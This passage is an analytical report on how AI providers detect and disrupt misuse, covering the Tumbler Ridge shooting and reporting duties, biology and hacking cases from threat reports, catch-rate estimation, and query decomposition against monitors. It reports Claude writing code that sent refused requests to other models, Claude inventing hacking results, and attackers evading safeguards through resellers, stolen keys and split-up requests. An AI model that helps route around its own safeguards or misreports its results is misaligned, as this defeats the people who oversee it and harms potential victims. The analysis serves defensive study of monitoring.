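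Anthropic soon moved in the same direction. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a planned system in which customers control the stored data, while automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any flags to the customer. More than a hundred organisations, including the largest American banks, helped to design it. Anthropic planned to roll out the system in phases from autumn 2026. Until it was ready, eligible customers were to have zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so Anthropic suspended for them a safeguard that it had recently called essential.

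| Arrangement | Where conversations stay | Compares separate requests | Who can read a flagged conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier zero retention | No copy with the provider | No | The customer, if it keeps a copy |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic | Yes | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or encrypted with OpenAI | Yes | The customer |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account | Yes | The customer |

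The two newer systems work well when the customer is honest. If a thief uses a bank's access key, or a bank employee tries to write malware, the bank's security team wants to know and can find out far more about the person than Anthropic could. But if the customer is responsible for the misuse, a flag that goes to the customer only warns the suspect. OpenAI at least receives enough information to close the account. It is unclear from Anthropic's announcement how much the company would learn from a flag.

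### Resellers and unknown users

A provider also needs to know how many people are using an account. Many legitimate customers build apps on a model and pass on questions from thousands of users. If one of those users asks for help with a weapon, banning the customer cuts off everyone else, but leaving the account open leaves the dangerous user with access.

OpenAI handles this with safety identifiers, which a customer can attach to each request to show which end user sent it. OpenAI can then restrict only that user. This works as long as the customer cooperates, but the field is optional, and a customer with something to hide can leave it empty or give several people the same identifier.

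Resellers that sell covert access have no reason to cooperate by supplying identifiers for their individual users. In the orthopoxvirus case, the reseller's customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude through their shared account in a matter of days. Such a history is poor evidence about any one customer. One person's dangerous requests can go unnoticed among other people's homework and programming, or several people's innocent questions can look like one person's dangerous project. A provider that applies Bayes' rule to the whole history is multiplying together evidence about different people. The provider could treat each account without user identifiers as one person and restrict it accordingly, which would at least give honest businesses a good reason to supply them.

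### The chikungunya platform

The chikungunya grant request that Anthropic's biological classifier blocked in May 2026 led to a much larger investigation. The applicants wanted to do gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. They aimed to change how well the virus spreads and evades immunity, and to select the most harmful variants in live animals. Chikungunya can cause severe pain and fever for weeks or months, and it has no licensed treatment. Because the virus also circulates naturally, a deliberate release would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary outbreak. The same research could also help develop vaccines.

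The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic thought this combination worrying enough to investigate further, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request.

The investigators found that the request would normally have gone through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions in countries that Anthropic does not serve. The platform sent their traffic through American infrastructure to get past the regional block, and through a service with zero data retention, which hid the content. The platform's developers programmed with Claude on accounts they obtained from grey-market resellers or under invented identities, and these accounts were outside the zero-retention service. The developers described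 academic researchers as customers who disliked being blocked, and built a mechanism that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

The word "normally" suggests luck played a part. If the blocked request had taken its usual route, the classifier might still have stopped it, but Anthropic would have had no stored conversation to investigate. Much of what the company learned about the platform probably came from the developers' accounts, where it could see their work.

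Anthropic banned all the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and notified governments and the other affected AI companies. The operator was back within days. Within weeks, the developers were working from consumer subscriptions they had registered under new identities, and the scientists still reached Claude through partners that offered zero retention.

The developers then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if a request Claude would normally reject still reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers had described the task as reducing unnecessary refusals. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude edited its written results. Anthropic infers from these documents that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. It says it is still banning accounts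 as it finds them.

How much a ban achieves depends on how fast the provider finds the replacement accounts. If an operator needs R days to return and the provider needs D days to find the new accounts, the operator has access for a share of the time equal to

D / (D + R)

If a banned operator takes three days to return and Anthropic takes thirty to detect the new account (the second figure is invented), the operator has access 91 per cent of the time. To cut this to half, Anthropic would have to find each new account within three days. Making accounts harder to open would increase R, the time to return, but it would also inconvenience every new customer. Here the classifiers did more than the bans, by making Claude unattractive for the most dangerous requests, which then went to a competitor's model. Any inspection of those requests then depended on the competitor, which is one reason for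 companies to share their findings.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Closing an account does not stop a person who intends to kill somebody. On 10 February 2026, according to the broadcaster DW, an 18-year-old killed two members of her family at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that around two dozen other people were injured.

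OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers then considered whether to ban it and whether to tell the police. They banned it but did not find "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities.

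The automated system and the reviewers had recognised the account as dangerous, and there were eight months to act. Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the attack, since that depends on what the police would have found and what the law would have let them do. But without a report, the police could not act on what OpenAI knew.

The ban didn't stop her from using ChatGPT either. She opened a second account, and OpenAI's system for recognising banned users failed to link it to the first. The company discovered the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. A ban can leave a provider knowing less than before, because a new account has no history to distinguish its owner from other users.

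OpenAI was also slow to disclose the account after the attack. The provincial government says that company representatives did not mention it at a previously arranged meeting with its officials the next day. Seek Your Sounds reports that OpenAI asked the province for a police contact the day after the meeting. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) that the company had contacted it after the shooting.

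Who made the decision in June 2025 is disputed. Victims and their families allege in lawsuits that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat against real people and recommended telling the RCMP. Thirty further complaints in September 2026 allege that the team responsible for public relations overruled the investigators. Bond quotes OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who calls it "absolutely false" that the head of that team was involved and denies that public relations had any influence.

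The conversations might settle whether the reviewers' judgement was reasonable, but OpenAI has not released them. British Columbia's attorney general said the company refused to share them with the province (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). Mother Jones published what it says are extracts but did not disclose its sources (The Canadian Press, *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats*, 2026). In October, the company challenged an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

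OpenAI began refining its criteria for referring accounts to the police, with help from experts, several months before the letter. Its earlier test was for imminent planning, but O'Leary pointed out that a user might be dangerous without ever telling ChatGPT the target, means and timing of an attack. The company made the criteria more flexible and brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it discovered it today. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. A provider that loosens its criteria could also apply them to accounts it has already banned, but OpenAI did not promise this in the letter.

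Governments have mostly made demands and proposals. Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canadians expect companies to escalate credible warning signs. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes urged the federal government to regulate chatbots under a revised version of that proposed law. By June the government had a digital safety bill that covered chatbots. Advocates in The Canadian Press' *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (2026) welcomed the bill but thought it insufficient.

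On 21 September, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, who had apologised in April for not alerting the police. Their case relies on a duty to warn that no court has applied to an AI company, according to Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026). The province's attorney general also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

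### Should the law require providers to report?

American law already requires providers to report one kind of material, apparent images of child sexual abuse. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag for this reason even under zero retention. Anthropic made 15,079 such reports in the first half of 2026. About five in six came from software that compares uploads with known images, so identifying the material usually took little judgement. Plans for violence cannot be matched this way, so a reviewer has to decide whether somebody is serious, writing a novel or venting.

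Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, argues that companies should be required to report violent threats because the only people who examine these safety systems also profit from them. A company that reports its users may lose customers, while one that keeps quiet usually faces no consequences. Tumbler Ridge also shows that companies can set the reporting threshold too high, as OpenAI conceded when it changed its own. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, has called for a national threshold, which would at least mean that whether the police find out doesn't depend on which chatbot an attacker uses.

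OpenAI's main argument for restraint is that a police visit can be very distressing for someone who has done nothing. This deserves weight, particularly because people confide in chatbots when they are already in distress. A legal duty to report users could also produce too many reports. If a company can be punished for missing an attacker but not for reporting an innocent person, its lawyers will advise it to report whenever there is any doubt. If Anthropic had reported one in a thousand of the accounts it banned in the first half of 2026, the authorities would have received 11,400 names, or 63 a day.

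A simple calculation helps to decide where the threshold should be. Let p be the probability that the user will attack, s the chance that a report leads the police to prevent it, H the harm of the attack, and C the harm of reporting an innocent person. A report does more good than harm when p·s·H is greater than (1 − p)·C. For small p, this is roughly

p > C / (s·H)

Suppose that an attack on a school is as bad as 10,000 needless police visits, and that the police would prevent one in five of the attacks they hear about. Reporting is then justified when p is above one in 2,000. Most people would expect a company to be much more certain than that before it calls the police. For an attack a thousand times worse, the threshold falls to one in two million, and a provider would have to report everyone who asked how to grow the virus in the earlier example.

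That conclusion is absurd because s depends on how many reports the police receive. Officers can look closely at a hundred cases a year, but with a hundred thousand they will barely read most, and s will fall close to zero. A sensible rule would therefore have providers report only their most serious cases, and let them report a possible biological attack on weaker evidence than a possible assault.

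Requiring a threat to be imminent makes even less sense for weapons of mass destruction than for shootings. As Bostrom pointed out, an attack is easier to intercept when it takes a long time to prepare. Somebody building a biological weapon might need months, and the police could stop them at almost any point. If the provider could report only strictly imminent threats, it would have to wait until the weapon was nearly ready.

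If providers must report only what they know, a reporting duty could also encourage them to know less, and zero retention is a respectable way to do that. Lawmakers could respond by requiring some automated monitoring across requests even where the provider's staff can't read them, but this would raise the wider privacy objections to monitoring. Some users would switch to unmonitored models, and attackers who knew about the duty would be among the first to do so.

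On balance, a narrow duty to report seems justified. It would apply when a human reviewer has concluded that a user is probably preparing to kill people, or that there is a smaller but real chance the user is preparing a mass-casualty attack. The provider would report to a specialised national office rather than a local police station, and would keep a record of close decisions so that somebody outside the company could check them. This duty might well have changed what happened in June 2025, if the plaintiffs are right about what OpenAI's investigators concluded.

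It would do much less about the chikungunya platform. The platform's scientists worked with military and civilian institutions in their own countries, so their local police would have had no reason to intervene. Anthropic told government authorities about the platform, but a foreign government's options against a state laboratory are mostly diplomatic.

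## What the companies' reports of disrupted misuse show

AI companies regularly publish accounts of misuse that they found and stopped. These reports are the best public evidence on whether premise 4 (stopping the attacker in time) holds in practice, although the companies choose the cases and judge their own success.

The first report came in February 2024, when OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had cut off five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used OpenAI's models for translation, research and simple programming. Google published a similar study of its Gemini models in January 2025 and found that state-linked hackers worked faster with AI but had gained no new abilities from it.

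OpenAI had disrupted and reported over 40 networks of accounts by October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). They included malware developers, scam centres and propagandists. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published that February, adds a romance scam run from Cambodia and a Chinese effort to silence critics that employed at least hundreds of people.

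Most of the propaganda campaigns that OpenAI found had reached almost nobody. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, describes two that spread much further, a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI rates such campaigns from 1 to 6 by how far their content spreads, and that few had risen above 2. OpenAI gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre whose local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators also circulated fake documents and recordings, one of which led the Bolivian government to deny that it was about to shut off water to La Paz.

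The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The earliest article that OpenAI found dates from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026, the month of the report, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026).

Anthropic's reports cover hacking more extensively. The August *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) contains ten cases, including one in which a criminal used Claude to steal data and demand ransoms that reached $500,000 or more. In November 2025, Anthropic published a report on a single espionage campaign, followed by a statistical study of banned accounts in June 2026 and the long threat report of September 2026, which also covers the biological cases described earlier.

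### Three hacking campaigns

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the espionage campaign. A group that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state chose about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had Claude do most of the hacking. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work on its own. In one example, it worked for one to four hours while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

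The cover story worked long enough for the campaign to get under way, but the sustained activity led Anthropic to detect it in mid-September 2025. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning organisations. It confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Claude had also hampered the group by exaggerating its results and occasionally inventing them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. But the group appears to have passed its access to some networks on to other teams, and banning Claude accounts does not remove intruders who are already inside a network.

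A Russian espionage group in the September 2026 report did more damage. Anthropic calls it GTG-20006 and says the evidence fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. It mainly targeted Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats, along with companies that make military drones. The group used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software began detecting one of the group's programs, AI agents altered and rebuilt the program until the software stopped detecting it. Defenders normally slow such groups by forcing them to make new tools, and this automation removes much of that delay.

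By the time of Anthropic's report, the group had targeted more than 20 organisations. It had taken email from at least eight of them, including a national prosecutor's office, and stolen the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. It had also taken more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. It does not say how it noticed the group or how long the group had been using Claude before Anthropic noticed.

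Criminals ran the third campaign. ShinyHunters is a loose collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic found several sets of accounts that it suspects belonged to the collective's affiliates. The users worked with their own tools but followed much the same plan. They gathered exposed or stolen passwords and access keys in bulk, had Claude explore each victim's systems, and then copied whatever customer data they could find. In one case, they went from a single stolen key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

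The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. One of them broke into a software company and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the affiliates and worked with authorities, other companies and victims to limit the damage. Here too, Anthropic does not explain what first drew its attention.

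Bans are particularly weak against this group because its members also stole their victims' keys to AI services. An attacker with a stock of stolen keys can return almost immediately after a ban. Requests made with a stolen key look like the victim's own, and the victim pays for them. The affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

### When the bans came

Anthropic disrupted all three campaigns in the sense that it banned the accounts it could link to them. But it detected each campaign only after the attackers had done harm by breaking into somebody's systems.

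The bans may still have prevented further harm. Let H be the total harm an operation would have done if nobody had intervened, h the harm it had done by the time of the ban, and q the share of the remaining harm that the attackers manage to do anyway, with a new account, another model or no model at all. The ban then prevents

(1 − q) · (H − h)

Suppose an operation had already done 60 per cent of its harm when the provider closed its accounts, and the attackers did 80 per cent of the rest by other means. The ban would have prevented a fifth of the remaining 40 per cent, or 8 per cent of the total. The real figures are hard to estimate, even for the provider. Most of the 30 targets of the Chinese campaign seem to have escaped, but some had presumably resisted the attack before Anthropic knew about it.

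Companies do sometimes act before an attacker has achieved anything. The table sets three such cases beside two late ones.

| Operation | What the provider did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| North Korean malware campaign | Banned two accounts before they sent a prompt | The wider campaign compromised over 140 victims |
| Chinese smear campaign against Japan's prime minister | ChatGPT refused to plan it | The operators apparently launched it without ChatGPT |
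| Fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Banned the account before the sites had built an audience | 8,913 articles appeared, most with little response |
| Extortion with Claude in 2025 | Banned the accounts after the thefts | At least 17 organisations may have been affected |
| Chinese hacking of Vietnamese infrastructure | Found it after nine months | The hackers appear to have breached telecoms providers and government databases |

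The North Korean case is the earliest detection in the table, and Anthropic reasonably counts it as a success. Its automated system recognised the accounts on the day the group created them in October 2024, and the group abandoned two others without using them. In the formula, h was zero for anything Claude might have contributed, but q was probably high because the campaign had other ways to write malware.

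OpenAI learned about the smear campaign because the same user, whom it links to Chinese law enforcement, later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports. According to OpenAI, the reports suggested that the operation had gone ahead after the refusal, and that the wider effort used AI models running on the operators' own computers. If OpenAI had closed the account immediately after the refusal, it might never have learned this.

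Even the French case is weaker evidence of prevention than it looks. Anthropic says it caught the network before the network could build a real audience, but it also says that influence operations often fail to find one. If Anthropic had left the fake sites alone, some might have become popular, or they might all have remained unread.

A catastrophic attack differs from all of these because the harm comes at the end. A spy does some harm with the first stolen email, but someone building a biological weapon kills nobody until the weapon is released. If detection comes before then, h is zero and all of the harm can still be prevented. The late detections in the hacking cases are therefore less discouraging than they first appear. But a checkpoint still has to detect the attacker before the preparation is finished. The hackers in Vietnam had used Claude for nine months when Anthropic's staff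 found them through a search rather than a routine alarm, and nine months might well be enough to finish a weapon.

The value of detection then depends almost entirely on q. A ban alone may leave q close to 1 if the attacker has already obtained the important advice or can get the rest elsewhere. An arrest brings q close to zero. The threat reports describe many bans and many cases where companies shared information with authorities, but they mention no arrest in the three campaigns above.

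Some harm happens too quickly for any account review to stop. Using Clio, Anthropic found a Russian-speaking developer who was writing malware with Claude. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a public site for scanning suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing the code. Only a monitor that blocked Claude's answer could have acted sooner.

### Catches without a catch rate

A list of catches does not show what share of misuse a company stops. That share, the catch rate, is the number of operations caught divided by all operations, including those that nobody noticed. If OpenAI missed ten other networks while catching 40, its catch rate was 80 per cent; if it missed 4,000, the rate was about 1 per cent. The published record would look the same in either case. A growing list could mean better detection or more misuse.

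The same difficulty affects figures that seem to show how misuse compares with legitimate use. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to commit them. Such an estimate is likely to miss a larger share of the harmful use than of the helpful use, because people who want to know whether a message is a scam say so, while scammers have good reason to present their work as ordinary translation or marketing.

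Companies sometimes learn of misuse from outsiders. Anthropic investigated a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that researches the Russian mercenary group Wagner. The operator had been using Claude to produce daily material for a local radio station. Anthropic's own systems had either missed this use or not yet alerted anyone to it.

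Ecologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark and release them, and then see how many of a second catch have marks. Two AI companies could do something similar with operations that use both their models. If the first company finds n₁ operations, the second finds n₂ and m are on both lists, the estimated total is

n₁ · n₂ / m

With 30 operations on one list, 20 on the other and 10 on both, the estimated total would be about 60. The companies would have found 40 between them and missed about 20. Such overlaps do occur, and OpenAI reports that an influence operation exposed by Anthropic in 2025 was linked to an actor whose accounts OpenAI had banned the year before. The method assumes that operations caught by one company are no more or less likely to be caught by the other, which is unlikely. Both companies will catch careless operators and miss careful ones, so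 the estimate would be too low and make the companies look better than they are. It would still be more informative than a list of successes.

A more direct test would be to hire people to imitate misuse over several weeks, with harmless targets, and record how many of them the provider catches and how soon. The red-teaming described earlier mostly measures whether a jailbreak gets an answer, and gives much less evidence of whether the provider would notice the account.

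The published cases are also a skewed sample. Anthropic states that its September 2026 cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical ones, so they make attackers look more inventive than they usually are. But companies can publish only the operations they catch, which leaves out the attackers who were best at hiding, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

Other choices seem to depend on what interests the company. In August 2026, OpenAI published a case about a Russian front organisation because the operation was unusually elaborate, though it had reached only small audiences. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which OpenAI released in June, describes two groups of accounts that were probably Chinese. One operation spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI put it in the lowest category of impact but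 argued that an attack on a company in a strategically important industry should cause concern. That may be so, but an equally ineffective operation against a company in another industry would have been less likely to get a report.

Much of what companies know about impact also comes from the attackers themselves. The operators of the Cambodian romance scam used ChatGPT to track their victims and income, and their records suggested they were making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify this. Staff who report to a demanding boss may exaggerate their results, and propagandists may too. In the October 2026 cases, OpenAI compared some of the operators' claims with public information. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI found that stories placed in established media had apparently reached more people than posts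 from fake accounts.

### 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's June 2026 study avoids some of these problems by counting many accounts instead of describing a few. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, which produced 13,873 observations.

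Guru and colleagues then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the person behind it, how much the model had contributed and the actual or potential damage. They added these factors together. Ordinary risk formulas multiply them, so a zero for any factor makes the whole score zero. With addition, an account that had built working malware with no known victim would still get a substantial score, which is sensible if the aim is to decide which accounts need attention. The score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

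The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Most users wanted help to prepare an attack, and 69 per cent used the model to develop tools such as malware. Only 54 of the 832 users had it help them move from one computer to another inside a network they had broken into, but these users had the highest average risk scores. Over the year, help with building tools became less common, while help with work inside a victim's systems became more common.

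The rise suggests that hackers are using AI for more dangerous work, though Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of it. The odds that an account was in the higher-risk group rose from 33:67 to 56:44. If the mix of attackers had stayed the same, Anthropic would have had to become roughly two and a half times better at catching and documenting higher-risk accounts, relative to low-risk ones, to produce that change. That is a large improvement for six months but not an impossible one, since investigators naturally concentrate on the worst cases.

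This is harder to judge because Guru and colleagues used only accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail to identify the techniques, and Anthropic probably has more detail about people it investigated closely. The rise probably reflects a real change in behaviour, since it fits the three campaigns above. But the change among hackers in general could be much larger or smaller than the change among these 832.

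The study also found that counting techniques is a poor way to recognise the most dangerous users. The Chinese espionage group got the maximum score of 100 but had used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users. The group stood out because it had built software around Claude to carry an attack from one stage to the next. A monitor that scores requests by the technique they mention would therefore have trouble ranking this group above an ordinary criminal.

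### Familiar methods with fewer people

The companies seem to disagree about what AI does for attackers. In October 2025, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given hackers new tactics or abilities they could not have got elsewhere. The people it banned were adding AI to work they already did, to save time or write better English. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that AI has given individuals and small groups abilities that only states used to have. It now regards intent, rather than sophistication, as the main difference between these smaller attackers and states.

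Much of the disagreement disappears on a closer reading. Anthropic also says that none of the attacks depended on a wholly new technique. Its claim is that attacks now require fewer people. In one of its cases, a single French-speaking activist went after 42 targets connected with European politics, got into at least 14, and built a search engine for exposing the personal details of a movement's supporters. A team of skilled people could have done this without AI, but enabling one person to do it is a large uplift even if every step is old.

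The dates of the cases also matter. In the cases OpenAI described in 2025, people asked a chatbot for pieces of code and used them elsewhere, while in most of Anthropic's later cases, agents carried out the attack themselves. OpenAI's view of propaganda has changed less. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI said the October 2026 campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier.

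Anthropic's claim that the gap has closed still goes somewhat further than its evidence. The company sees only attackers who use Claude and has no comparable group working without AI. ShinyHunters was already carrying out large thefts, so it is unclear how many of these break-ins its affiliates would have managed anyway. The Russian group's campaign involved phone malware, compromised hotel networks and a sustained interest in particular officials, which suggests that a state service still has resources and patience that a lone activist lacks.

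The hacking cases strongly support premise 1 (decisive gain) for hacking. They do not carry over easily to biological weapons. An AI agent can break into a computer by itself, but a person currently has to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work to make a biological weapon.

### How little of the record concerns catastrophe

OpenAI's reports from October 2025, February 2026 and October 2026 and Anthropic's from August and November 2025 contain 27 case studies, judging by their headings. The cases cover hacking, fraud, propaganda, and the surveillance or silencing of critics. None concerns a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Anthropic's September 2026 report adds cases of biological misuse and conventional weapons, but the biological cases involve working scientists whom Anthropic does not accuse of intending harm. The published record therefore contains no clear example of someone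 using a model to prepare to kill thousands of people, which is what the checkpoint is meant to stop.

Some of the hacking could have led to something worse. The ShinyHunters affiliates claimed they could control electric car charging in the homes of an energy company's customers, and the hackers in Vietnam appear to have entered telecommunications networks. But the hackers wanted money and information, and none of these operations came near Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

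Mass murderers may be absent from the companies' reports because there are very few of them, because they do not use these models, or because the companies miss them or refer cases to the authorities without publicising them. Suppose that ten attackers have used a provider's models, and that each has a 30 per cent chance of being caught and publicly reported. The probability that none would appear in the reports is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. If each attacker's chance is only 5 per cent, that probability rises to about 60 per cent. The absence of such cases is therefore fair evidence against the combination of many attackers and a good monitor, but it is equally consistent with very few attackers or a poor monitor.

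Anthropic also reports that only one of its cases involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and in that case somebody tried to copy a model's abilities. The stricter safeguards on these models may have kept attackers away. But some misuse may not have been found yet, because Fable had been available for less than three months when the reporting period ended, and finding the hackers in Vietnam took three times as long.

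Even success at catching hackers would be weak evidence that companies could catch a biological attacker. The Chinese group gave itself away by the volume and persistence of its activity, with Claude at times performing several operations a second. Someone planning an epidemic might send a few dozen questions over several months, no more than an ordinary biology student would.

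## Splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking requests

Someone planning an attack can make a few dozen questions even harder to notice by splitting the harmful task into requests that each look harmless, then combining the answers. This technique, called query decomposition, is a serious problem for premise 3 (recognition), because a more accurate classifier does not help if the text it classifies contains no evidence of harm.

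The exact definition depends on the monitor. Let s(x) be the score that a monitor gives to a text x, and θ the threshold at which it raises a flag. The requests q₁ to qₙ are a decomposition of a harmful task if

s(qᵢ) < θ for every i, and s(q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) ≥ θ

where the plus signs mean that the monitor reads the requests together. With a threshold of 0.5, ten requests might score between 0.1 and 0.3 each, while the same ten on one page score 0.9. If the provider lowers the threshold to 0.2, some of the ten will trigger it, and the attacker has to split the task more finely.

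This definition includes users who split up a task without meaning to hide it. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) gives the example of an attacker who detonated a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. The attacker had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The attacker may simply have wanted answers to these questions and not have been trying to disguise a larger one.

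Unlike a decomposition, a jailbreak gets an answer that the provider forbids. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that no single answer in a decomposition has to be forbidden. The harm appears only when somebody combines the answers, so a provider could fix every jailbreak and still be vulnerable to decomposition.

Ordinary dual-use work also involves requests that could serve a harmful purpose, but the researcher hides nothing. A vaccine developer who asks ten questions about a virus would probably be happy to explain the project behind them, while an attacker who splits a task leaves its purpose out of every request.

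### What a defender has to join up

An attacker can separate the parts at four levels, and each requires the defender to connect more:

| Where the parts are | What the defender must connect | Who is able to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Within a conversation | Earlier and later messages | A monitor that reads the whole conversation |
| Across sessions | Separate conversations on one account | A provider that keeps records or a running tally |
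| Across accounts | Accounts controlled by one person or group | A provider that can link the accounts |
| Across providers | Accounts at different companies | Only companies that share information |

Even the first level can be difficult. Some business software sends requests to OpenAI without labelling which conversation they belong to. OpenAI says its monitor for misbehaviour by Astra still reads these requests but cannot connect them into a complete sequence. Zero data retention also makes it difficult to connect requests across sessions, and resellers make it difficult to connect them across accounts.

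### A rocket programme and a purchasing office

The clearest real case of splitting across sessions comes from a group in northern Yemen that Anthropic calls GTG-87001. The group was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. It used Claude in place of software engineers to write the programs that steer and stabilise a vehicle in flight. The members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research, and a third reviewing the code.

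Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The members hid what the software was for and divided the work so that no single session revealed the whole plan. They then test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, because within hours they asked Claude to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic found the group through an internal investigation into suspected weapons work and banned its accounts, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that ran offline without Claude. Anthropic has no evidence that the group put a working weapon into service.

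In the Russian case, GTG-27006, a user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau had Claude look for suppliers and middlemen, request quotations and draft tender documents. The goods included German magnetometers, aircrew oxygen systems and several thousand space-grade solar wafers. Anthropic says such activity is particularly hard to detect because each request seems mundane.

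But the same user also had Claude write briefings for the bureau's director, which openly described the plan as a way around European trade controls. A monitor that judged only the requests for quotations would have seen little evidence of this, but one that followed the account could have found the plan's purpose stated in writing. OpenAI learned of the smear campaign against Japan's prime minister in much the same way, from status reports. People who rely on a model for all their office work may eventually ask it to describe the whole plan, though a lone attacker with no boss to brief has less reason to do so.

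Some operations also split their work among AI companies. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks of April 2026. A small model from another company suggested replies for the real people the studio had hired, and an image model made profile pictures. The studio may have chosen each model for its price or abilities rather than for secrecy. Still, Anthropic reports that the deception was not visible in any one exchange, and no single provider saw the whole operation. The people behind the smear campaign also used other models.

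### Monitors that remember

Researchers have begun to test monitors that track more than the current request. Within a conversation, these monitors are good at detecting that something is wrong but bad at identifying when it went wrong. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In the transcripts of split-up tasks, the user typically divided a harmful goal into seven requests.

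The team's preferred monitors, which evaluate the agent's actions rather than the messages sent to it, reached an AUC of 0.95 on these tasks. AUC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

The team then asked whether the first flag came at a useful moment. In one transcript, the agent commits at message 25 to sending an email that tricks people into revealing their passwords, and at message 68 it mails the stolen data to the attacker. A flag at message 25 could prevent the theft, one at message 1 would interrupt work that was still harmless, and one at message 71 would be too late. Every monitor timed its flags poorly on split-up tasks, a weakness that matters most when an agent is acting on live computers.

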